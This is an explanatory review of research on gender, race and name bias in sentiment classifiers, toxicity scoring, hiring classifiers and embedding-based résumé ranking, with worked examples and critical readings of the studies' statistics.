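In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) tested 219 systems that 50 teams had submitted to a competition. Each system predicted either how positive a tweet was or how strongly it expressed anger, fear, joy or sadness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The organisers gave the teams 8,640 extra sentences without revealing their purpose. These sentences, such as "The conversation with Ebony was heartbreaking", came from 11 templates in which only the person and the emotion word varied.

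For each template and emotion word, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the average score for 20 African American names with the average for 20 European American names. The table shows how many systems gave one group significantly higher scores, after a strict correction for the number of tests.

| What the system predicts | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant difference |
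|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Positive sentiment | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Most systems associated African American names with negative emotions. Of the 36 systems that predicted positive sentiment, 22 gave higher scores to sentences about women and nine gave higher scores to sentences about men.

The differences are small. Among the 29 systems that favoured European American names, the African American average was only 0.011 lower in the sentence pairs where it was lower. The largest difference for any single pair in the study was 0.34, but average differences stayed within 0.03. Averaging over 20 names removes much of the noise, so tiny racial differences are easier to detect. Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave open whether differences of this size matter in practice. They also found that systems without a significant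 difference tended to predict the emotions of real tweets poorly, so a developer who chose the most accurate system would usually have chosen a biased one.

The study does not establish whether word embeddings caused the bias, because the teams combined many kinds of vectors, word lists and training data. The organisers' own baseline used only the words in the training tweets, with no embedding, and its scores for the two groups of names differed by less than 0.002. Its small bias was also in the opposite direction, with more positive sentiment for African American names. The pattern in the table therefore probably did not come from the competition's labelled tweets. It may have come from the embeddings, emotion word lists or additional tweets that teams brought in.

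### The Perspective API

Some readers told Speer that no serious developer would build a system like the one in her tutorial. In August 2017, she answered with *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, about the Perspective API. This service, from Google's sister company Jigsaw, estimates how likely people are to perceive a comment as toxic, so that websites can moderate discussions. Speer typed in her own examples:

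| Sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Hello, my name is Emily | 4% |
| Hello, my name is Shaniqua | 21% |
| Let's go get Italian food | 9% |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 29% |
| Christianity is a major world religion | 37% |
| Islam is a major world religion | 66% |

Speer claimed that Perspective worked exactly like her cautionary example, using word2vec to determine which words are bad. Perspective did not use word2vec, and she corrected the claim in April 2018 after hearing from the Perspective team, but she maintained that the service had learned the same biases.

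The team replied that Perspective had no inherent bias against non-White names. It said that Perspective's vocabulary included all the typical White names but not names such as "DeShawn", and that the higher scores were a side effect of how it handled unknown words. This may explain the scores for names, but it does not help a commenter called DeShawn, whose name still raises the score. It is also unlikely to explain the food sentences, since "Mexican" is a common word. In a public statement printed by Fortune (2017), Jigsaw called Perspective an early-stage technology that would improve over time.

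Google later gave a more convincing explanation for a related problem. Journalists had found that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87% for toxicity, according to a 2017 Engadget article in the AI Incident Database. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes a second audit of the training data, which found that most comments mentioning race, religion or gender were labelled toxic. A classifier trained on such comments can learn to treat the words themselves as toxic. Debiasing the embedding would not have been enough to prevent this, because the bias came from the labelled examples. In Speer's tutorial, the labelled examples were just a list of opinion words, and the bias came from the word vectors.

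Jigsaw also told VentureBeat, for *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*, that most customers act only on scores above a threshold between 70% and 90%. None of Speer's six sentences would have crossed it, though the one about Islam came close. But a slightly rude comment could cross the threshold because it also mentions Mexicans or Muslims. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says Perspective will end on 31 December 2026.

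### Newer sentiment models

Contextual models can still score sentences differently depending on the cuisine they mention. Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023) describes a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which users had downloaded more than 3.7 million times in the previous month. It classified a sentence about Cantonese food as negative with about 98% confidence and one about Polish food as negative with nearly 99%, but rated Indian food 86% positive. It also classified going out for barbecue as negative with 98% confidence and "Let's go eat babies" as positive with 97%. The model must label every sentence positive or negative, even if it is neither, and these results look erratic as well as prejudiced.

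*A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (2024) tested several widely available classifiers on tweets with names from different countries inserted. The predicted sentiment varied substantially by country. The less expected a name was, based on the underlying language model's training text, the less positive the sentiment tended to be. This resembles the problem with rare names in static embeddings, although the 2024 result is a correlation and the mechanism may be different.

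There is less evidence on the large language models of 2025 and 2026. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) tests how models judge a sentence's sentiment towards a named person, such as Angela Merkel. It reports a slight negative bias in some cases, which it links to how common non-Western names are among negative sentiments.

Other studies give models names or nationalities but don't measure sentiment. In a question-answering test, *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) replaced explicit nationalities with typical names from the same countries. The models made fewer stereotyped errors but still made some. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) tested six models that run on a user's own computer. The models filled a gap in a sentence with one of two first names, 300,000 times in total. They preferred White names,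 but race had a smaller effect than gender, age or popularity, and the results varied greatly with the sentence. A model that prefers one name in a gap would not necessarily give a lower score to a review by someone with the other name.

When Luo and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 58,000 reviews of imaginary restaurants, it used fewer words about luxury for Latin American restaurants than for European ones, and more words about cheapness and cleanliness for Asian ones. The team set the price level and sentiment in the prompts and balanced both across cuisines, so the differences came from the model. A sentiment classifier trained on such reviews could pick up the same associations.

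*An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (2026) gave models restaurant names from Yelp's data and varied the dialect of English in which the user asked for a recommendation. When the request was in Indian English, a Mistral model recommended about three more Indian restaurants on average, and a Llama model about two more. Here the bias, if it is one, favours the immigrant cuisine. The extra recommendations may reflect a reasonable guess about the user's taste or a stereotype that people who write Indian English want Indian food, and their number alone doesn't show which users would have been happy with them.

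## What happens when embeddings feed a hiring classifier?

Speer's sentiment classifier learned from a list of opinion words, but a hiring classifier learns from data about people, such as past applicants and the ratings recruiters gave them. Prejudice can therefore enter through the labels as well as the vectors, and outsiders cannot easily tell which one caused a biased result. They have the same difficulty with the best-known case, a tool that Amazon abandoned.

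### Amazon's résumé tool

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes a program that Amazon had been developing since 2014. A team of about a dozen people in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. The program rated candidates from one to five stars. It learned from résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

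By 2015, Amazon had noticed that its program was not rating candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The program marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as writing code, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally, but this did not rule out other forms of discrimination.

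Amazon had disbanded the team behind the recruiting tool by early 2017. Besides its gender bias, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The details come from five people who spoke anonymously.

Nobody has shown that word embeddings contributed to the bias in Amazon's recruiting tool. Dastin does not mention them, and a list of 50,000 terms is equally consistent with a model that gives each term its own weight and one that looks up each term's vector. The team could have used word2vec, which had been available since 2013, but would not have needed it. If applicants with "women's" on their résumés had received lower ratings in the past, a simple model could learn that penalty from the résumés alone.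 Dastin also does not report what the models were trained to predict, such as who got an interview or who got the job. Finding out whether embeddings made the bias worse would require knowing whether the tool also penalised words that had never appeared on the résumés it learned from.

The tool is therefore evidence about biased training data, not about biased vectors. Amazon has since described another system, which suggests jobs that match a candidate's résumé. Scientists monitor its suggestions for fairness, and recruiters review them all.

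### How a penalty spreads to other words

The simplest hiring classifier averages the vectors of the words in a résumé to get a vector x, then computes the score θ · x + b, as Speer's program did. Training adjusts the weights θ one résumé at a time. If the employer rejected the applicant, a step of logistic regression changes the weights to

θ − η p x

where p is the probability of acceptance that the model had given the résumé and η is a small step size. For an accepted applicant, the step adds η (1 − p) x instead. The weights thus move away from the vectors of rejected résumés and towards those of accepted ones.

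Suppose the vectors are women's = (0.8, 0.6), netball = (0.6, 0.8) and rugby = (−0.6, 0.8). The weights θ start at zero, and after many steps the net effect of the word "women's" is to subtract its vector once, so θ = (−0.8, −0.6). "Women's" now scores −1. "Netball" scores −0.96, although no rejected applicant mentioned it, and "rugby" scores 0.

A bag-of-words model represents a text only by which words it contains, and gives each word its own weight. The same training would leave the weight of "netball" at zero. An engineer could also repair this model by setting the weight of "women's" to zero, but in a model that uses word vectors, the penalty on "netball" would remain.

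This spreading is why classifiers use embeddings. It lets a classifier give credit for a programming language that is missing from its training data but similar to one that appears there. The spreading matters most for words that are rare in the training data, because further training can correct the scores of common ones. If many successful applicants had played netball, for example, further training steps would raise the score of "netball" again.

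### 397,340 biographies

Employers rarely publish their applicants' résumés. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, used online biographies instead. They searched web pages from 2014 to 2018 for lines that began with a name and a phrase such as "is a registered nurse", and kept the 28 most frequent occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). These biographies are usually in the third person, so the pronouns show the subject's gender, at least as "he" or "she". The classifier has to predict the occupation from the biography with its first sentence removed.

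Identifying people's occupations from their biographies is a small part of recruiting. A recruiter who searches the web for surgeons needs a program that recognises them, and will miss any surgeon whose biography the program misclassifies. But the task does not involve judging how good each surgeon is.

The team compared three ways to represent a biography. The first was a bag of words, and the second was the average of the words' fastText vectors, which are static embeddings. The third was a recurrent neural network that starts from the same vectors, processes the text in both directions and learns an attention weight for each word.

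The true positive rate for an occupation is the share of its members whom the classifier correctly assigns to it. The gender gap is the women's rate minus the men's. The bag-of-words classifier correctly classified 71% of male surgeons but 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 percentage points.

The gap between women's and men's rates closely followed the share of women in each occupation. The gender in the minority had the lower rate.

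| Representation | Correlation between gap and share of women | The same, after scrubbing | Predictions that change when gender words are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Average of word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

The correlation is almost as high for the bag of words, which uses no embedding, so biased vectors cannot be the main cause of the pattern. A classifier trained only for accuracy will produce it from the labels. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) lists the number of women and men in each occupation, though the two column headings are apparently swapped. With the headings corrected, the table has 20,805 male and 20,298 female physicians, and 11,637 male and 2,023 female surgeons. If these were the only two occupations, the most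 accurate classifier would label a man a surgeon once his biography fitted a surgeon 1.8 times as well as a physician, but a woman's biography would have to fit 10 times as well. Female surgeons with less clear-cut biographies would then be classified as physicians.

The last column of the table comes from a test similar to Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, swapped "he" with "she" and "Mr" with "Ms", and left the rest of each biography unchanged. The classifier using averaged word vectors was more than twice as sensitive to these changes as the one using a bag of words. Deleting the name may account for some of that difference, because it also shifts the average. The recurrent network used the same vectors and was the least sensitive of the three, so the effect depends on how a classifier uses an embedding as well as on the embedding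 itself. The bag-of-words classifier recognised some female rappers and male paralegals only after the swap. Before the swap, it had most often mistaken these rappers for models and these paralegals for attorneys.

Large language models have gaps too, even without training on these labels. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) had Llama 3.1, a Meta model from 2024, name the profession for each biography in a smaller version of the same dataset. It was right 72.4% of the time, and the root mean square of the gap across professions was 28.5 percentage points. With four existing debiasing methods, the root mean square was between 25.9 and 30.4, though the paper reports a clearer improvement from its own method. Professions with few biographies may account for part of such a high number, because their gaps are noisy and squaring gives the largest gaps the most weight.

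### How a gap deepens an imbalance

Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, or 146 of every 1,000. The classifier would correctly identify 54.5% of those women, about 80, and 71% of the 854 men, about 606. Women would therefore make up 11.6% of the 686 surgeons identified.

Each round multiplies the ratio of women to men by the ratio of their true positive rates, here 0.545/0.71 = 0.77. If the surgeons the classifier identified in one round were the only candidates in the next and the rates stayed the same, women's share would fall to 9.2% after two rounds and 7.2% after three. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds with the recurrent network. They let the gap in true positive rates grow as the minority's share shrank, in line with the pattern across occupations, which makes the decline faster.

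The single-round calculation needs no assumption beyond the measured rates, but it counts only real surgeons, and a recruiter's list would also include people the classifier mistook for surgeons. The simulation is more speculative because it assumes that people enter a profession only through the classifier, whereas medical schools supply new surgeons every year. It does show how several filters in a row, such as a search, a screening program and a shortlist, could each remove a few more women even though no single filter looks very unfair.

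### What scrubbing leaves behind

The obvious remedy is scrubbing, or deleting explicit signs of gender from the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and the titles Mr, Mrs and Ms. Accuracy stayed roughly the same and the gaps shrank, but the remaining gaps still followed the share of women in the occupation.

To measure how much gender information remained in the scrubbed texts, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict gender from them. They used 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation gave no clue. The bag-of-words classifier reached 65.5% accuracy and the recurrent network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The network relied most on the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". Deleting these as well would not be enough, because too many other words correlate with gender.

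The occupation classifier trained on scrubbed texts also relied more on substitutes for the removed words. It gave "women" more attention in every occupation than the classifier trained on full texts did, even in occupations with almost no gap between women and men. A classifier can therefore use gender without treating women and men differently on average.

In an experiment reported in the paper's appendix, De-Arteaga and colleagues took the recurrent network trained on scrubbed biographies, which did not contain "she", and gave it biographies that did. It assigned "she" far more attention than the network that had seen the word throughout training. They attribute this to the embedding, since the vector of "she" resembles those of words the network had learned to use. A developer who scrubs the training data but not the incoming applications could therefore get a classifier that reacts more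 strongly to "she" than one trained on unscrubbed data. Attention only indicates how much a word counts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the word helped or harmed the women concerned.

The gap that remains after scrubbing may arise because women and men describe the same work differently, or specialise in different fields within an occupation, rather than because the classifier is biased. The data cannot separate these explanations, but a qualified woman whom the program misses is disadvantaged whatever the cause.

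### Debiased vectors that made the gap larger

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues claimed that debiased embeddings "can be used in applications without amplifying gender bias". Three years later, Prost, Bolukbasi and a third researcher tested this claim on the biographies. They trained the same kind of recurrent network on 100-dimensional GloVe vectors, and kept the vectors fixed so that training could not reintroduce what debiasing had removed. They also trained a second classifier to predict gender from the network's internal summary of each biography.

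| Input to the network | Accuracy | Average gap in true positive rates | Accuracy at predicting gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Original GloVe, scrubbed text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |
| Projection of every word, no equalizing | 81.5% | 0.103 | – |
| Equalizing only | 81.7% | 0.080 | – |

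The gap here is the size of the difference between women's and men's rates, regardless of which is lower. Hard debiasing, the 2016 method, increased the gap by almost a third. Prost and colleagues suggest this happened because the method deliberately keeps the gender of words such as "she" and "his".

About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral. In the original vectors, each of them has a small positive or negative component along the gender direction that has little to do with the biography's subject. Averaged over all words, the component was −0.166 in men's biographies and −0.138 in women's, and the two groups overlapped so much that the average was a poor guide to any one person's gender. Gender-specific words alone separated women and men cleanly on either side of zero.

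Suppose a biography has 100 words, five of them gendered, each with a component along the gender direction of 0.3 for a woman or −0.3 for a man. Together they add 0.015 or −0.015 to the biography's average. If the neutral words' contribution varies between −0.18 and −0.12 across biographies, that variation obscures the contribution of the gendered words. Hard debiasing sets the neutral words' contribution to zero, leaving only 0.015 or −0.015, so the sign alone is enough to identify the person's gender.

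Strong debiasing applies the projection to every word and then equalizes the pairs, which gives "he" and "she" the same vector, so the classifier can't tell them apart. It reduced the gap as much as scrubbing did but lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for scrubbing. Prost and colleagues think accuracy fell less because debiasing leaves a genderless pronoun in the sentence, while scrubbing removes the word entirely.

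Projection without equalizing raised the gap here from 0.091 to 0.103, which counts against Dev and Phillips's recommendation of that simpler method earlier in 2019. The gap probably grew because "he" and "she" still differ in other directions after the projection, and the network can learn to use those.

The noise explanation is plausible but unproven. A network with attention does not have to average all the words, and it could already pick out the pronouns in the original vectors, which is probably why gender was 86% predictable before debiasing. Hard debiasing raised this figure by only two points, a small change compared with the increase in the gap. Prost and colleagues also report only one result per method, so a second training run might give somewhat different numbers. The difference between 0.119 and 0.069 is the safest conclusion. Keeping the gender of "she" intact, the selling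 point of the 2016 method, is a poor choice for a classifier that doesn't need to know who is a woman.

### Nine embeddings and 24,000 invented CVs

Newer text embedding models read whole sentences, so they might reveal more or less about gender than static vectors do. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) compared nine embeddings using FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic CVs. Each CV has a short biography, structured data such as education, experience and languages, and three suitability scores: one unbiased, one biased by gender and one biased by ethnicity. The researchers trained on the gender-biased scores, as an employer with prejudiced records would, and used the unbiased ones only to check the results.

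They first trained a network to predict gender from the structured data and the biography's vector.

| Embedding | Accuracy, original biographies | Accuracy, scrubbed biographies |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 98.5% | 74.5% |
| GloVe | 97.6% | 75.7% |
| BERT | 99.0% | 77.4% |
| RoBERTa | 96.9% | 76.8% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 99.2% | 76.6% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 99.5% | 80.2% |

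The other three embeddings fall within the same ranges. This kind of leakage has barely changed over a decade of progress in embeddings, and OpenAI's larger model, which probably captures the most detail in a text, leaks the most after scrubbing. These figures are higher than the 65.5% to 68.2% from *Bias in Bios*, possibly because De-Arteaga and colleagues balanced women and men within each occupation, whereas FairCVdb is balanced by occupational sector, and occupations within a sector can still indicate gender.

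The team then trained a network to predict the gender-biased score, with and without an adversary. The adversarial version has three parts. A shared encoder turns the CV into an internal vector z, one branch predicts the score from z, and another predicts gender from z. Training minimises

L = L(score) + λ L(gender)

where each L is a prediction error and λ sets the weight of the second. By itself, this would make the encoder better at conveying gender. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the gender branch prevents that. It passes z on unchanged, but when the correction signal travels back from the gender branch, it flips the sign. If increasing some weight in the encoder would help the gender branch, training therefore decreases that weight. The gender branch keeps trying to find gender in z, and the encoder keeps learning to hide it.

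To see who would benefit, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys took the 100 best candidates by unbiased score and counted how many were also in the network's top 100. The percentages they report correspond to 49 men and 51 women. The table converts the percentages back into numbers of people.

| Training | GloVe: men, women found | RoBERTa: men, women found | OpenAI large: men, women found |
|---|---|---|---|
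| Original biographies | 48, 18 | 44, 18 | 47, 24 |
| Original biographies, adversary | 42, 34 | 44, 35 | 47, 29 |
| Scrubbed biographies | 40, 31 | 39, 34 | 42, 36 |
| Scrubbed biographies, adversary | 43, 36 | 43, 32 | 41, 37 |

With GloVe and the original texts, the network found all but one of the best men but only 18 of the 51 best women. Its top 100 contained 81 men and 19 women. The team had already considered fairness when choosing the network's settings, by penalising differences between the distributions of women's and men's scores.

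The adversary narrowed the gap between women and men for all nine embeddings when the biographies were unscrubbed. But scrubbing without an adversary brought the two sexes' score distributions closer together for every embedding, and put more equal numbers of women and men in the top 100 for every embedding except GloVe. Adding the adversary to scrubbed texts narrowed the top-100 gap for five embeddings and widened it for four. One person changes that gap by about two percentage points, so many of these last differences may be chance, but the increase from 18 women to 31 or more is much too large to be.

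Leakage also predicted the outcome poorly. Gender was easiest to recover from OpenAI's larger model after scrubbing, yet the network that used this model found more of the best women than any other network trained on scrubbed texts without an adversary. That network apparently made little use of the gender information available to it.

Scrubbing may work less well in practice than it does here, because both the CVs and the bias are artificial. Real recruiters may also have marked down career breaks or part-time work, and scrubbing leaves these facts in the CV. The team calls for validation on real recruitment data before anyone uses the method.

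### Gender in résumés written by a machine

Many applicants now have a language model write their résumé, which can add signs of gender that the applicant never supplied. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 German and Turkish names, then had language models write a résumé for every combination. Since the qualifications were the same for every name, any consistent difference between the résumés had to come from the name.

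Names and personal details were removed, and gendered job titles such as "Beraterin" (female consultant) were converted to a common form. A classifier using only weighted word counts, without any embedding, still predicted the gender of the removed name with 82.5% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% for one of the Qwen 3 models. The strongest clue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to write "Fachmann" and Gemini "Profi". Ethnicity was barely detectable, with accuracies of 50% to 52% for the same three models.

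Part of this leakage comes from a flaw in the scrubbing, which merged "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" but left "Fachkraft" as a separate word. Merging all three would remove that clue, but a developer would have to know about it first. Leininger and colleagues stress that leakage is a precondition for discrimination, not proof of it.

An English-language experiment in the journal *PNAS* examined both résumé writing and screening. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. After they removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified it with 81% accuracy. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) reports that the bias accumulates from writing to screening and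 affects both ratings and recommended salaries.

However, the difference in screening scores between women and men was close to zero when averaged over all occupations. An audit that reported only this average would have missed that women did worse in some occupations dominated by men and better in some dominated by women. The classifiers in *Bias in Bios* similarly favoured whichever sex was already in the majority.

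## What happens when embeddings rank job candidates?

A hiring classifier learns from an employer's past decisions, but a similarity ranker can work without them. In its simplest form, it turns the job advertisement and every résumé into vectors and sorts the résumés by their cosine similarity to the advertisement. If this ranking depends on applicants' demographic group, bias in the employer's past decisions can't be the cause.

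In the introduction to their 2016 paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine someone searching a university's web pages for a doctoral student in computer science. Two students' pages differ only in the names John and Mary. An embedding helps the search engine because it treats "graduate research assistant" as close in meaning to "PhD student". But it also places computing terms nearer to male names than to female ones, so the search engine would rank John's page higher. The team did not build such a search engine or measure the effect.

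### A gap of 0.002

Suppose each page has 100 words and the ranker averages their vectors. If the query's vector has a dot product of 0.3 with "John" and 0.1 with "Mary", swapping one name for the other changes the page's average dot product with the query by 0.2/100, or 0.002. Rescaling the average vector to length one makes the gap somewhat larger, but it usually stays in the third decimal place.

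Now suppose that John is one of five applicants and the employer interviews the top three:

| Applicant | Cosine with the advertisement | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.741 | yes |
| B | 0.733 | yes |
| John | 0.728 | yes |
| D | 0.727 | no |
| E | 0.715 | no |

The same applicant would score 0.726 under the name Mary and lose the interview to D, but Applicant A could lose 0.013 and still make the list. A small difference in scores therefore matters only to applicants near the cut-off, and a large pool has more of them. If 1,000 applicants were spread evenly over a range of 0.1, a difference of 0.002 would move an applicant 20 places.

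### The same résumés under 80 names

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three text embedding models: E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. In April 2024, these were the best open models of their size at retrieving documents on the MTEB benchmark. All three are based on the language model Mistral-7B, and SFR was made by training E5 further, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated models would be.

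The team took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from public datasets, covering nine occupations such as chief executive, accountant and secondary school teacher. They first checked that the ranker worked on résumés without names. Résumés from the advertised occupation had a cosine 0.0437 higher on average than those from other occupations. The ranker can therefore detect relevant experience, but this gap is only about 22 times the invented gap between John and Mary.

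Next, they put a name at the top of each résumé. They used 20 first names for each of four groups (Black women, Black men, White women and White men), always with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés with the highest cosine similarity. An occupation with 20 résumés has 1,600 named copies, of which 160 are selected.

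Every group had the same number of copies, so an unbiased ranker would select all groups about equally often. The team used a chi-square test to estimate whether the selection counts differed by more than chance would explain. With three models and nine occupations, each comparison consisted of 27 tests.

| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
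| White / Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male / female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men / White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women / Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women / Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men / Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the clearest result, shown in the last row, résumés with white men's names did better than otherwise identical résumés with Black men's names in every occupation and with every model.

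These percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants, so 85.1% doesn't mean that a White applicant beats an equally qualified Black applicant 85 times out of 100. A test can also be significant when the difference is small. For engineers, taking the top 10% for each of 112 job descriptions gives about 25,000 selections. If the test treats these selections as independent, a split of 50.7% to 49.3% is significant. They are not independent, because the same names and résumés recur for every job description. The table is therefore better evidence of the direction of the differences than of their size.

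The gender results are also hard to reconcile. Black women did better than Black men in most tests, and White women did slightly better than White men, but men did better when the team combined the races. Wilson and Caliskan do not explain this reversal. The cut-off may be the reason. If White names score higher, combining the races makes it harder for Black names to reach the top 10% and easier for White names, so the result depends on different parts of each group's score distribution. The 51.9% for men is therefore much weaker evidence of a general preference than the comparison between White and Black men.

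Mary ranks below John because the embedding associates computing with men, so she should have an advantage in occupations associated with women. Wilson and Caliskan did not find this pattern. Female names had the advantage in some tests for engineers, 15% of whom are women in the United States, but in none for human resources workers, 77% of whom are women. The researchers suggest that the models treat White and male names as a default across occupations. That could explain the results for race, but it fits poorly with the tests in which female names did better than male names of the same race.

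### Common names and short résumés

White people outnumber Black people in the United States by about 5.5 to 1, so Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in text as the Black men's names. Black women's names were about as frequent as Black men's. Mistral's training data is secret, so they counted names in Dolma, a public corpus of 3.1 trillion tokens. They repeated the test twice, once with White names that were as common as the Black ones and once with résumés cut down to a name and a job title.

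| Version of the test | White names favoured | Black names favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Full résumés, White names more common | 85.1% | 8.6% |
| Name and job title only, White names more common | 62.9% | 33.3% |
| Full résumés, names equally common | 22.2% | 51.9% |

The main result reverses when the names are equally common, so the models may favour common names, which were mostly White in this test, rather than White names as such. Similarly, the rare names looked unpleasant in static embeddings partly because they were rare.

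The right version depends on the question. A researcher has to hold name frequency constant to find out whether a model associates Black names with worse applicants. But if the question is whether Black applicants would lose out in practice, the names should be as common as those of real applicants, because being ranked lower for having a rare name is still a disadvantage. The ratio of 5.5, however, compares the sizes of two populations. A typical White name may not be 5.5 times as common as a typical Black one, because that also depends on how many different names each group uses.

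The frequency counts are rough too. "May" is the most frequent name on the lists, with 281 million occurrences, but most of these must be the month or the verb. "May" occurs 63 times as often as "Jerome", yet "Jerome Williams" occurs almost four times as often as "May Williams". "Mohammad Williams" occurs three times in the corpus, while "John Williams", the name of a famous film composer, occurs 643,330 times.

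Equalising the name frequencies introduced other differences. The less common White names include "Ethel", "Mildred" and "Wilbert", which suggest an older applicant, and "Timmy" and "Scotty", which look informal on a résumé. The list of White women's names includes "Elmer", which is usually a man's name. The reversal is strong evidence that the choice of names can decide the outcome, but it doesn't show that the models prefer Black applicants when everything else is equal.

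Wilson and Caliskan conclude that shorter résumés lead to more bias, because a name makes up more of the text. With shorter résumés, the share of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 63% to 85.2%. The whole increase came from tests that favoured women, while the share favouring men stayed at 51.9%. For race, the share was already so high that it could hardly rise, but fewer tests favoured White names. Length therefore affects which group benefits as well as how often a name matters. An applicant's name could have more influence on the ranking of a one-page résumé than on that of a five-page one.

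### Two audits from the staffing industry

*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) compared six multilingual embedding models. Yadav works at the staffing company Randstad but used none of its data or production models. Yadav measured the cosine similarity between women's and men's biographies within each of the 28 occupations in the *Bias in Bios* data, and counted a high average as low bias.

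The first version of the analysis treated every pair of one woman and one man as a separate observation. A thousand women and a thousand men form a million pairs, but these come from only 2,000 biographies, each of which occurs in a thousand pairs. The largest occupation had up to 290 million pairs. With so many observations, the test returned a p-value near zero for a difference of 0.0046 between two models. Yadav replaced this test with one that uses one score per occupation, which leaves 28 observations.

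Even with the corrected test, one difference was highly significant. The base model, a version of E5, scored 0.776. A copy trained by knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs, scored 0.599, and the score fell in all 28 occupations. But this result was unstable when Yadav subtracted the average vector or removed the directions with the most variation, and in some cases its sign reversed.

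This can happen because of how the bias score is calculated. If training makes all biographies less alike, the average cosine between women's and men's biographies falls, as do the averages for pairs of women and pairs of men. Suppose all three averages fall from 0.78 to 0.60. The bias score then looks worse, though the model distinguishes women from men no better than before. Comparing the average for mixed pairs with the averages for same-sex pairs would avoid the problem.

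Yadav therefore relies on a second benchmark, StereoSet, which compares how close a sentence is to a stereotyped continuation and to one that contradicts the stereotype. For professions, both distilled models placed sentences closer to the stereotyped continuations, by 0.0129 and 0.0066. Yadav ran 24 such tests without correcting for their number, and only the first of these two results (p = 0.0004) would remain significant after a strict correction. This is some evidence that distillation increased stereotyping in one model. Yadav did not rank any candidates, so the audit cannot show whether anyone would lose a place.

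In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested how an embedding model ranks job candidates. For each of five jobs, language models wrote 100 résumés without personal details, then added such details while keeping the qualifications the same. The baseline applicant was a young man with a French name who lived nearby, spoke only French and had no disability. The embedding model, a small one from the EmbeddingGemma family fine-tuned on pairs of jobs and résumés, ranked the candidates by cosine similarity.

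The paper describes its method as changing one attribute at a time, but each of the nine versions tested changes two to four. For example, one turns the baseline applicant into an older woman with a disability. If her score changes, readers can't tell whether sex, age or disability was responsible.

All nine versions scored slightly higher than the baseline on average, by 0.0013 to 0.0074. But candidates moved an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places out of 100, and 0.8 to 1.6 of the ten places on each shortlist went to different candidates. Yashwant and colleagues conclude that stable scores do not guarantee a stable ranking, and that auditors should measure both.

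That conclusion is sound, but the candidates moved because the added details raised some scores more than others, not because the average scores changed. The program ranked each version only against other résumés of the same version, so the order would have stayed the same if every résumé had gained exactly 0.0074. The average changes don't show how much the gains differed between résumés.

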